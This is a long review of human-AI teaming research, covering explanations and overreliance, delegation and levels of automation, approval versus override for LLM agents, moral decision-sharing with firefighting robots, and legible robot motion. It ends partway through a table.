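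The results for the beer reviews were worse than in this example. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and overall accuracy stayed about level, so people must have lost roughly five percentage points of accuracy when the AI was wrong for every point they gained when it was right.

Book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

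People can also use explanations as a reading aid. When participants described how they had worked, 29 mentioned using the highlighted words to read faster, and only 17 mentioned using explanations to check the AI's reasoning. The highlights saved time, but someone who reads only the words that led the AI to its answer may miss words that contradict that answer.

The National Academies, drawing on a 2004 model by Lee and See, describe several ways an explanation can raise trust. A person may trust a system because its manner is reassuring, because it uses expert language, or because its reasoning holds up. Only the reasoning helps the person tell a right answer from a wrong one. A robot that reports "thermal signature consistent with two adults" may sound more competent than one that reports "warm shapes", even if both have detected a radiator and not people.

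### Explanations from language models

Newer experiments find the same pattern with large language models, which can produce a fluent justification for almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on the models' answers, including incorrect ones. Inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce this overreliance when people noticed them, so a designer who removes them may be removing a useful warning.

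*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studied people who could not verify a model's answers. Some saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before giving an answer, while others saw a summary of the trace or an explanation written afterwards. Traces and later explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. There is also evidence that traces do not faithfully represent the model's computation, so even someone who studies a trace carefully may misunderstand how the model works.

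Only one format, called "dual explanation", helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a dual explanation gives the case both for and against an answer, this result fits a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues. Participants judging beer reviews were less inclined to follow wrong recommendations when the evidence for both possible verdicts was highlighted than when only one side was. In the main experiment, however, showing both sides did not significantly change overall accuracy.

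These studies concern answers to questions, but an agent in a team also acts. In *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024), people built a simulated computer network with an AI teammate. The person powered the devices and connected the cables, while the AI configured the software. Participants rated the teammate as more trustworthy and more competent when it explained less.

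More explanation doesn't always increase confidence. Connecting cables requires little knowledge of why a teammate chose a software setting, so the extra reasons may have mostly distracted people. The ratings don't show whether people relied on the AI appropriately. A designer who used them to choose between the two versions would pick the one that explained less without knowing which led to better decisions.

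### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice about effort. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when:

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of accepting wrong advice > effort of checking

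An explanation helps people reject wrong advice if it makes checking the advice much easier than doing the task alone. In many earlier experiments, explanations did not make checking that much easier. For instance, reading an AI's argument about a passage can take about as much effort as reading the passage.

An experiment tested this with mazes. Participants had to find which of four exits connected to the start, and an AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

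The highlighted path made no detectable difference to overreliance in small and medium mazes. In the largest, a 50-by-50 grid, it reduced overreliance and improved accuracy, because following a line is much easier than searching the maze. The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") did not help; people had to trace each step on the maze themselves.

Making errors more obvious reduced overreliance further. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. In a separate test, people overrelied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. These results suggest that explanations don't inevitably make people complacent. The same person might catch an error or accept it, depending on how much effort it takes to see and how much they stand to gain.

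The mazes were a favourable case, however, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A language model's explanation of a wrong answer may contain no such flaw, or only one that an expert would notice. This probably explains much of the difference between the maze results and the results for people who could not verify a model's answers, since an explanation cannot make checking easier if people have nothing to check it against.

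This is a reason for the search robot to show evidence rather than give arguments. If it reports that a floor is safe "because structural risk is low", the explanation gives the firefighter nothing to check. A thermal image of the floor with the robot's planned path drawn on it would let her spot a hot patch in a second or two. The image is useful only if she knows what a dangerous floor looks like, so it may help an experienced firefighter but only reassure a new one.

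The inequality also implies that checking has to become easier as agents improve. If a robot's error rate falls from one in five to one in fifty and errors remain just as serious, a check is worth only a tenth as much effort. People who stop checking such a robot may be acting reasonably on most days, but they will still miss the rare mistake unless it is obvious.

### Reasons before, during and after the task

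The time an explanation takes matters most when the person is busy. According to the National Academies, people generally can't absorb long explanations under high workload, so Miller's case for explaining a system before or after a task applies especially to long ones. If the robot proposes a search order before anyone enters the house, the firefighter can consider its reasons while she decides whether to approve the order. A minute into the search, the same explanation would interrupt her while she is directing her crew.

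Explanations can also be too long. The National Academies criticise "soliloquies", which lay out everything that led to a conclusion when the person wanted to know one thing. Hauptman and colleagues describe an experiment by Paleja and colleagues (2021) in which people played the building game Minecraft with an AI teammate. Explanations helped novices perform better but did not clearly help experienced players. A full decision tree, which maps out the agent's possible choices, overloaded the novices.

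The adaptive version of RescueBot was meant to solve both problems by giving most reasons only once and sending fewer messages late in the round. It did not differ significantly from the fully explainable version on awareness, trust, understanding or reliance. This suggests that people may need to hear a reason only once if the agent's rule stays the same. But with groups of 18, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The fully explainable version did not increase workload either, so the shorter messages had little chance to show an advantage in this game.

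Designers can also use timing to make people think before they accept advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with "cognitive forcing", which includes making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. Participants accepted less wrong advice, but also less right advice. They did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least, so a design team that relied on user satisfaction would probably remove the delay. In a burning building, a forced wait could also do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

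Explaining an agent in advance works only while the explanation remains true. The National Academies point out that systems that learn or receive remote updates can change their behaviour without the operator noticing. They call for ways to tell operators quickly what has changed, perhaps by building on what they already understand. If an update makes the search robot check bedrooms before kitchens, a one-line notice at the start of the shift would correct the firefighter's expectations before she has to rely on them.

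## How human control affects predictability and workload

Making an agent easier to direct can also make it more predictable, without adding anything to the operator's display. For example, when a firefighter gives a search robot an order, she also learns what to expect from it.

But control also adds work, because operators have to learn, remember and choose between all the commands, modes and overrides that a designer adds. *Delegation Interfaces* (Parasuraman and Miller, 2006) lists higher workload and extra training among the drawbacks that automation can have for operators. More options can even make the robot harder to predict. If it waits at closed doors in one mode and pushes through them in another, the firefighter can't predict what it will do at the next door unless she remembers which mode she chose.

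Orders make the robot more predictable only to the people who know about them. If the firefighter sends the robot to the basement and her commander then sends it upstairs without telling her, she will still expect it in the basement and may send a colleague in behind it. The more people can redirect the robot, the less each of them can infer from their own last order about what it is doing. The brigade could let only one person give orders, but everyone else would lose control of the robot. Alternatively, the robot could announce each new order to the whole crew, who would then have to pay attention to the announcements.

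Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, suggest that a machine should put shared goals, such as a commander's, ahead of its immediate partner's when they conflict. The partner then has to know the commander's goals to predict what the machine will do. Chiou and Lee also warn that people who face too many options may tire of deciding and leave both the work and the sense of responsibility to the machine. Adding controls could therefore reduce how much control people exercise, though Chiou and Lee base their argument on theory, without an experiment.

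### Adaptive and adaptable automation

An adaptive search robot, which changes its own role, might take over the steering when it detects that the firefighter is overloaded. With an adaptable robot, the firefighter would press a button to hand over the steering.

*Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems* (Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes, 2012) describes four things an adaptive system can change: who does a task, when it happens, how the person and the system communicate, and what information the person receives. The state of the person, the task, the surroundings or the system itself may trigger the change. For example, when the Communications Scheduler, built for soldiers, detects high workload, it sorts incoming messages by importance and stops delivering them automatically, so the soldier has to fetch them. This protects the soldier's attention, but a soldier who doesn't notice the change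 could think no messages have arrived.

Adaptive systems also have to predict what people need, and a wrong prediction can be worse than no help. In an example from Feigh and colleagues, a pilot's engine fails and the system offers weather updates instead of nearby places to land. Even when the prediction is right, dividing a task between a person and a machine creates new work, because the person has to monitor the machine and coordinate with it.

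People using adaptable automation know about each change because they make it themselves, but they have to find the time to do so. For example, thick smoke and constant radio traffic make handing over the steering more useful to a firefighter, but they also leave her less attention for deciding when to do it.

Accuracy may matter more to users than predictability. In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) varied both in an adaptive computer interface. Improving either made users more satisfied, but accuracy had the stronger effect on their performance and on how much they used the adaptive features. People may therefore tolerate some surprises from a system that usually gives them what they need. This may not apply to a robot that can take over the steering, because doing so at the wrong moment could cause more harm than an unhelpful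 change on a computer screen.

Designers can also let the system suggest a change and leave the decision to the user. *What Role Can Adaptive Support Play in an Adaptable System?* recommends combining the two approaches when users don't customise software effectively on their own. Bunt tested a system called MICA, which recommended changes to the interface, estimated how much time they would save and explained why. Users preferred this to customising without help. Suggestions keep users informed about changes, but users still have to stop and respond to each one.

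### Competence, workload and unpredictability

*Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a three-way trade-off among competence, workload and unpredictability. Competence is how well the whole system, including the person, does the right thing in the circumstances. Workload is the effort this requires of the person, and unpredictability is how uncertain the person is about what the automation will do. For a given level of competence, reducing either workload or unpredictability tends to increase the other.

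Fitting a system's behaviour to the situation requires decisions by either a person or the machine. These take effort if the person makes them, but if the machine does, the person doesn't know the results in advance. The only other choice is to leave those decisions out, which makes the system simple and predictable but less competent.

A drone task from *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) can illustrate how human control affects predictability and workload. An operator has to launch the drone, fly it through a series of waypoints to a target and take a picture. Here are three ways to design the flight when there is a storm on the direct route.

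| Design | Operator's work | What happens at the storm | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator sets every waypoint | Plans the whole route | The operator notices the storm and enters a new route | Low workload |
| The software plans the route and changes it when necessary | Names the target | The drone goes round the storm by a route the operator did not choose | Predictability |
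| The drone always flies straight to the target | Names the target | The drone flies into the storm | Competence |

The trade-off between predictability and workload varies with how much effort each decision takes and how easily the person can anticipate the machine's decisions. IHMC's virtual arm, for instance, reduced the work of giving a command without making the robot less predictable. A drone that always passes storms on the south side would be easier to predict than one that searches for the fastest route, though its trips would sometimes take longer.

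### Delegating a task with limits

Miller and Parasuraman propose delegation as a way to improve this trade-off. The operator gives the machine a task much as a supervisor would brief an employee, choosing how much to specify. Their prototype, Playbook, is named after a sports team's set of rehearsed moves. The operator calls a "play", such as flying over a target, and may add instructions about how to carry it out. The operator and the machine must share a breakdown of the task into subtasks, which defines what the play includes.

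A single instruction can make the machine much more predictable. If the operator tells the drone to stay south of a river, she can rule out everywhere north of it without planning any waypoints, though she still doesn't know the drone's exact route. The restriction may also rule out the best route, in which case the drone will perform less well.

Miller's 2005 paper separates three aspects of delegation that a single scale of automation would combine. Abstraction is how broad the task is. Telling an assistant "Get me to Los Angeles on Monday" leaves it more to decide than telling it to book a non-stop flight through a particular website. Aggregation is how many resources the assistant may use, such as $100 or $5,000. Authority is how far the assistant may go without checking back, and Miller divides it into seven levels.

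| Authority | What the machine may do | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting | Nothing |
| Inform | Plan and act, then report | Reading the report, with no power to change the action |
| Override | Act unless the person steps in | Watching, and stepping in soon enough |
| Approval | Plan, but act only with permission | Reviewing each plan |
| Recommend | Suggest a plan | Choosing the plan and who carries it out |
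| Monitor | Comment on the person's plan | Planning and acting |
| None | Nothing | Everything |

Given these distinctions, more autonomy doesn't have to mean less control. The operator can hand the entire flight over to the drone but keep the right to approve the plan. She can also give the drone full authority over the route but require her approval before take-off.

If the drone's task has four parts and each can have any of the seven levels of authority, there are 7⁴, or 2,401, possible arrangements. An operator who sets each part separately may forget which ones the drone will do without asking. Giving every part the same level leaves only seven arrangements to remember, but the operator will have to approve some parts unnecessarily, or the drone will do some parts more independently than the operator wants.

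Miller points out that a person may not override the system soon enough, and that the override may itself make the system unstable. A right to override also saves little effort if the person has to watch everything to use it. Miller later raised the same problem about full transparency.

### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Pilots can lose track of what automation is doing when designers add options faster than they add feedback. In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how pilots worked with highly automated aircraft. The automation had several modes for the same manoeuvre. A descent, for instance, could follow a chosen angle or a chosen vertical speed. Some modes also changed without a new command, such as when the aircraft reached a selected altitude. Sarter and Woods found that even experienced pilots sometimes lost track of the active mode or failed to anticipate a change.

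Mode confusion occurs when a pilot gives a command that would be right in one mode while the aircraft is in another, or expects the aircraft to behave as it would in a mode that is no longer active. The automation's flexibility gives the pilot more control only if she knows how the aircraft will respond to her inputs.

An Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992, killing 87 people, may have crashed because the crew confused two descent modes. They could use one knob to set either the angle of descent or the vertical speed. A display of "-3.3" meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet per minute at approach speed, while "-33" meant a vertical speed of 3,300 feet per minute. Investigators could not establish exactly what the crew had done, but they considered a mix-up between the modes one of the likely explanations. Airbus later changed the display to show vertical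 speed with all four digits.

That change kept both modes and made them easier to tell apart, so at least part of the conflict between flexibility and predictability came from the display. People still had to look at the display, and each additional mode would need its own clear indicator.

*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a control scheme for fleets of uncrewed naval boats and lists mode confusion among the scheme's drawbacks. The boats would carry out routine manoeuvres on their own and report afterwards, but would wait for a person before taking safety-critical actions. To limit confusion, the operator would set these modes before the mission and could lock critical tasks so that nobody could make them automatic later. The interface would also show which rule applied to each action.

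This protection is weaker in part of the scheme, where a boat may also carry out a safety-critical action if a visible countdown ends without a veto. The countdown makes the timing predictable, but it replaces approval with a right to override, so an operator who is busy elsewhere would consent by doing nothing. Only four naval experts evaluated the designs, two for the early versions and two for the combined one. Their preference for mixing levels of automation is a reason to test the scheme with working crews, but it doesn't show that crews will avoid mode confusion.

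### Editing a language model's plan

Agents built on large language models carry out tasks by calling other software, such as a flight-booking service. People can control them by reviewing the plan before work starts, approving individual steps or interrupting the agent while it works. Reviewing the plan seems like an efficient compromise, because the person sees what the agent intends to do and can correct the whole plan at once.

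*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now far behind current ones. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulation. One group accepted the agent's plan and let the agent carry it out. Another could edit the plan, a third could supervise the execution, and a fourth could do both. Supervisors checked each action before it ran and could give feedback or specify a different action.

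The table shows how often each task ended correctly.

| Task | Neither | Plan editing only | Supervision only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book return flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
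| Average | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages did not differ significantly, because involvement helped with some tasks and harmed others. Editing helped with the currency task, where the original plan put both transactions in a single step. The agent could perform only one action for each main step, so it always missed one of them. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people managed to do it, even though the tutorial had explained the rule. They had to predict how the agent would carry out the plan, which is hard to tell from a plan that reads well to a person.

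In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and editing it made the results significantly worse. Edits also lowered the quality of the correct plans in the flight and trip tasks. People deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times, so some may have removed details that looked redundant but that the agent needed. The experiment may also have encouraged unnecessary changes by presenting editing as part of the job, and 104 of the 121 people who could edit changed at least one plan.

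Supervision helped most with the trip. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request, and people who checked the choice could replace it. Reviewing the plan could not have caught this error, because the agent made it only when it acted. Even with supervision, more than three-quarters of the trips were wrong.

Without supervision, editing added 10 percentage points on the currency task, where the plan was flawed, and subtracted 20 on the alarm task, where it was correct. If these two tasks were typical, editing would help on average only if more than two plans in three were flawed. The actual threshold will vary with the task, and editing led to no clear gain on the other two flawed plans, for the credit card and the repair. Still, routine editing becomes harder to justify as agents produce better plans, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to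 fix and more correct plans to damage.

He et al. found that editing plans or supervising their execution did not generally improve the match between people's trust and the plans' quality, either. Their measure is too strict in places, because it counts trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. The credit card plan was imperfect but succeeded 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting it was reasonable. The currency task doesn't have this problem, because its unedited plan failed every time. Among people who could not edit that plan, 89% of one group and 80% of the other still trusted it to work.

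People who edited plans also reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising the execution increased effort. A designer could reduce this workload by directing people to the few choices that matter, such as which itinerary to book, instead of asking them to inspect everything. He et al. likewise recommend fitting the kind of involvement to the task and the user.

### Approving steps and interrupting

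Many people stop approving each step as they get used to an agent. The evidence comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. When Anthropic studied how people used it, its default settings required the user to approve each action, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces the study. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

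However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, with the rate rising from 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) to about 9%. A plausible explanation is that they had switched from checking every step in advance to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, or in Miller's terms, from approval to override.

The figures don't prove that this works better. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. People who kept using the agent and people who gave up may also have differed from the start. An interruption shows only that the user stopped the agent, not that the agent was making a mistake or that the user stopped it in time.

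Anthropic has since made a more autonomous setting, auto mode, the default on several of its plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had approved 97% of permission requests and warns that manual review can become a habit. An approval rate this high would be appropriate if nearly all the actions were safe. But if 1,000 requests include ten harmful ones and a user rejects 30, the approval rate is 97% whether she caught all ten or none.

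The better evidence is Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with manual review, in which auto mode did as well or better on every measure the company tested. This suggests that a system that asks for permission more often doesn't necessarily give people more effective control. Anthropic also reports that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25% more sets of code changes. Productive users may have been the first to adopt auto mode, so the setting may not account for the whole difference.

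The equivalent for the search robot would be asking permission at every doorway. After 50 safe doorways, the firefighter would probably press "yes" without looking. If the robot asked only before entering a room with a weakened floor, it would interrupt her less and each request would be more informative. Like reporting by exception, this depends on the robot recognising the danger, and she would have to know that it doesn't ask about anything else.

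### Sharing moral decisions with an agent

People may want to make some decisions themselves even if an agent could make them competently. Verhagen studied this with 72 people who supervised a simulated firefighting robot. Decisions included whether to send firefighters into a dangerous building to rescue a victim. The robot predicted how morally sensitive each decision was, on a scale from 0 to 6, and either kept the decision or passed it to the person. The person could always take a decision back from the robot or hand one to it.

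The predictions came from formulas fitted to the judgements of 54 people in an earlier survey. For sending in a firefighter to rescue someone, the formula was:

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes before the building may collapse − 1.91 if the temperature is below the safety limit − 0.48 if the victim is close to the source of the fire

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. The less autonomous version left any decision with a sensitivity above 3.5 to the person, and the more autonomous version left only those above 5. Suppose the building may collapse in 50 minutes, the temperature is above the limit and the victim is far from the source. The sensitivity is 6.47 − 2.5, or 3.97, so the less autonomous robot asks the person and the more autonomous one decides. If the building may collapse in 20 minutes instead, the sensitivity is 5.47 and both robots ask.

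Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot (they saw it as more ethical and sincere) and agreed more with how it divided the decisions, but they did not consider it more competent. Verhagen concludes that people prefer more involvement to greater robot autonomy. The direct evidence for that preference is modest. Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed the difference between the robots, and of those, 22 preferred the less autonomous one and 11 preferred the other. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

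One robot passed 71% of the decisions to participants and the other only 19%. Participants saw a sensitivity score with each decision, yet nearly half did not work out that the robots treated the scores differently. They could direct the robot at any moment without having a good idea of when it would involve them.

Participants also used their control less than Verhagen thought they should. In the earlier survey, people became uncomfortable with a robot making decisions rated above about 4.2. When the more autonomous robot kept decisions at or above that level, participants took over only 27% of them. Leaving the others to the robot may not always have been a mistake, since 4.2 is an average level of comfort and individuals can reasonably differ. Still, letting people take over seems to protect them less than having the robot hand over the decision without being asked.

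Involvement had a drawback here too. Verhagen found that the experience of being in control, which included time pressure and keeping an overview, was the weakest part of a participant's control in 26% of cases with the less autonomous robot and 12% with the more autonomous one.

Participants who saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option took more decisions back from the robot than those who saw only its prediction and its decision about who should choose. A third group also saw how much each circumstance, such as the temperature, had added to the score, which made no clear difference. With the more autonomous robot, the increase among people who saw the consequences was largest for the most sensitive decisions, which suggests that the explanation did more than make them reluctant to delegate in general.

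In many advice-taking experiments, by contrast, explanations made people more willing to accept a machine's recommendations. Those explanations usually supported one answer, whereas a list of consequences shows what is at stake in both options and may remind people that they have a choice to make.

The overall link between explanation and intervention was weak (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.086), and the experiment doesn't show that people made better decisions. Most participants rescued every victim whichever robot they worked with. Verhagen wrote the consequences by hand before the experiment. A robot in a real fire would have to work them out itself, and a list of plausible but wrong consequences could lead people to take over for bad reasons.

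### A robot that proposes where to go

Verhagen then built TEAMS (Transparent and Explainable Autonomy for Mapping and Searching), a system that lets a firefighter choose where a robot goes next without having to steer it. The operator marks doors, victims and obstacles on a map. The robot scores possible destinations using 22 rules based on discussions with firefighters. The rules account for travel time, clutter along the way and the distance to whatever the operator has marked. The robot proposes the three highest-scoring places, the operator picks one, and the robot drives there by itself. A chart compares the best and worst places on each factor, so the operator can see why some score higher than others.

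The operator always knows where the robot is going because she chose the destination from a short list, but she cannot send it anywhere that isn't on the list.

Four people tried both TEAMS and joystick steering with a small robot in a mock building. They faced away from it and saw only a blurred camera image and a map, as they might in smoke. The table gives the median results for sessions of up to 15 minutes.

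| | Joystick | TEAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

These figures are rough because so few people took part. TEAMS seemed safer but much slower, and in a real search, missing two-thirds of the victims would matter more than a few bumps. Practice might narrow the gap, since most participants said the system became easy to use once they had learned it. But part of the delay is built into the design, because the system stops after every short move for the operator to choose, and one participant complained that it allowed only small steps.

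Direct control did not make the robot predictable, either. Two of the four participants described the joystick-controlled robot as unpredictable, and all four found it hard to steer properly. Each press of the joystick produced a short movement of fixed length, and the robot queued further presses, so someone who pressed too often would see it keep moving after she wanted it to stop. Two participants also noticed a delay in the camera picture. People can predict what a robot will do from their own commands only if it carries them out promptly and they can see the result.

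The participants generally appreciated TEAMS, but 26 other people who watched screen recordings preferred the joystick. They rated the operator's workload at 50 out of 100 with TEAMS and 39 with the joystick. Verhagen plausibly argues that viewers can't see from a video how hard steering is. The participants had also watched a ten-minute introduction to TEAMS before using it. The viewers may still have noticed a real problem, since some participants also found that the screen showed more than they needed, and two hardly used the chart that explained the robot's choices.

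An expert experienced in steering firefighting robots also watched the recordings and thought TEAMS would reduce workload. He recommended adding an option for full manual control when none of the three destinations was suitable. He also suggested changing the robot's rules to fit the task, for instance by having it map a building quickly before returning to the victims. Both changes would make the system more competent, but they would give the operator more to keep track of. She would need to know whether she or the robot was steering, and a robot following the mapping rules might drive past a victim she expected it to approach. Verhagen has not yet tested either change.

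## When predictable behaviour conflicts with clear intent and better performance

A search robot can move exactly as a firefighter expects and still leave her unsure where it is going. Suppose two doors stand close together at the far end of a hall. If the robot drives straight towards one, for most of the way she cannot tell which. Swinging out to one side would show its choice earlier, but she would not expect it to take a detour across an empty hall.

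Predictability can also conflict with better performance. After a software update, the robot may make fewer mistakes but make them in situations where a firefighter who knew the old version has learned to trust it. Researchers have expressed both conflicts in formulas that show how large each one is and when it disappears.

### Showing a goal through movement

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argue that legibility and predictability can contradict each other. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write more carefully for others than in a diary, where a friend would expect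 to find their usual scrawl.

Their model assumes that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. A path becomes exponentially less probable as its cost rises (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−cost of path)

This also gives the predictability score, which is simply exp(−cost). To infer the goal from an unfinished path, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

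P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−cost so far − lowest remaining cost to goal) ÷ exp(−lowest cost from start to goal)

A goal is therefore probable if the path so far would be an efficient way to reach it.

Suppose the doors, A and B, are each 10 metres from the robot's starting point, the firefighter initially considers them equally likely, and the cost is the distance in metres. The cost so far and the distance from the start are the same for both doors, so they cancel out and only the remaining distances matter. Halfway along the straight path to A, the robot is 5.0 metres from A and 5.5 from B. The probability that it is heading for A is exp(−5.0) ÷ (exp(−5.0) + exp(−5.5)), or 0.62. The table compares this with a curved path that first swings away from B.

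| | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled so far | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Distance remaining to A | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Distance remaining to B | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| Probability that the goal is A | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Length of the whole path to A | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| Probability of the whole path, relative to the straight one, if A is known | 1 | 0.20 |

The curve makes the goal much clearer, but someone who already knew the goal would think the whole curved path only a fifth as likely as the straight one. Nearly a third of the gain in clarity comes from watching the robot for longer, because even on the straight path the probability of A would reach 0.70 after 6.4 metres.

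These figures also depend on how strongly the observer expects short paths. If each metre counted twice as much, the probability of A on the curved path would rise to 0.98, and the path's relative probability would fall to 0.04. A designer who misjudges this expectation could make the robot exaggerate too much or too little.

To score a whole path, Dragan and Srinivasa average the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early part:

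legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

One possible weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. The planner starts with the most predictable path and adjusts it in small steps to raise the score. This produces the exaggerated curve, although nobody programs the robot to exaggerate.

### How people read the robot's path

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the model with 432 people recruited online. They made slowed-down videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a person, each heading for one of two objects that were close together. Some participants knew the goal, drew the path they expected and then rated how well each video matched it. Others didn't know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it.

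Participants rated the direct path 0.8 points closer to their expectations than the path designed to be legible, on a seven-point scale. The legible path led to faster correct guesses, averaging 6.75 on a combined measure of speed and accuracy, against 5.73 for the direct path. Both differences were statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in each measure.

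The direct path was not more predictable for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, each imagined a different movement. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. Correct formulas can still give the wrong answer if the designer doesn't know what the observer expects the robot to minimise.

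Another problem is that the legibility score can keep rising as the path becomes more extreme. The model assumes the robot must be heading for one of the listed goals, but a real observer may decide the robot is broken or doing something else. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore set an upper limit on the path's cost, which they call a trust region.

They tested seven limits with 297 people, using the moving dot. People guessed the goal better as the limit rose from the minimum, which allowed only the direct path, to 40, but their guesses did not improve further up to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a movement and guessed the goal. They were more confident with a limit of 40 than with either extreme, and at 320 they were more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal. Legible motion therefore needs some departure from the expected path, but it must still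 be predictable enough for people to recognise its purpose.

Participants in these studies watched videos and had no work of their own to coordinate with the robot. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, also tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task with a person and a robot. The results suggested that both kinds of motion can improve performance and make collaboration more fluent. But findings with other robots and movements have been mixed, and a straight reach has sometimes shown the goal as well as a curved one.

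### When the conflict disappears

The need for a curved path depends on the scene. If the doors are far apart, a straight path soon rules one out. If the robot is heading for the middle of three doors in a row, the straight path is also the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest another door. The conflict is greatest when the goals are close together, and it can then affect safety as well as efficiency. In one of Dragan and Srinivasa's examples, the planner distinguishes between two goals by moving the path closer to an obstacle than an observer would expect.

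The conflict also depends on motion being the robot's only signal. If the firefighter sent the robot to A, she already knows its goal, and the detour takes extra time without giving her new information. If she didn't send it, a light on the robot or a mark on her tablet could identify the door while the robot took the direct route. She would have to notice the signal, so a curved path may still be useful when she is watching the robot but has no time to check the tablet. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, treat legible and predictable behaviour as implicit signalling and suggest that showing upcoming actions in mixed reality could help.

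### Explicable, predictable and legible plans

The same questions arise when a robot plans a sequence of actions, such as searching rooms and opening doors. Chakraborti and colleagues separate three properties that researchers had often confused.

| Property | What the observer assumes about the goal | What makes a plan score well |
|---|---|---|
| Explicable | The goal is known | The plan is close to what the observer expects |
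| Predictable | The goal is known | The actions so far leave few ways to continue |
| Legible | Several goals are possible | The actions so far fit few of those goals |

A plan can be explicable without being predictable. If two equally short corridors lead to the basement, the firefighter would find either route sensible but couldn't tell in advance which one the robot would take. If the robot instead turns into a longer corridor with no side doors, its plan becomes predictable without being explicable, because she can see where it will go next but may still wonder why it went that way.

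Dragan and Srinivasa's "predictable" combines these two properties, because their observer expects a single best path. The distinction matters for design because the remedies differ. A robot choosing between equally good corridors can remove the uncertainty by always taking the left one, without travelling farther. If the robot's route seems wrong to the firefighter, either the route or the firefighter's expectations must change.

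Those expectations may also change with experience. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people need explicable behaviour less as they get used to a robot's quirks. They expect predictable and legible behaviour to remain useful, because even someone who understands the robot perfectly still needs to know which of several reasonable things it will do next. Dragan and Srinivasa report preliminary evidence that practice helps people anticipate a robot's movements, but much less when those movements are unnatural.

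### Explaining an unexpected plan

A robot can explain a surprising plan instead of switching to a less efficient one that people expect. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) gives a method for choosing between these options. In the paper's example, a robot enters a damaged building while a commander outside relies on an old map. Rubble has blocked the route the commander expects, but collapsed walls have opened another.

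The robot can clear some of the rubble and stay fairly close to the expected route, which requires it to correct only one fact on the commander's map. Or it can take the new, cheaper route and correct three facts. In both cases, the corrections must be enough to make the plan look like the best one available. Among the plans that meet this condition, the robot picks the one that minimises:

number of facts explained + α × extra cost compared with the robot's cheapest plan

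A designer sets α, which determines how much the extra cost matters relative to explanation. A low value suits a robot with a poor radio link, which should avoid long messages, while a high value suits one with a low battery, which should avoid long routes.

In an experiment with similar maps, the plans had the following average costs.

| Plan | Facts explained | Cost to the robot |
|---|---|---|
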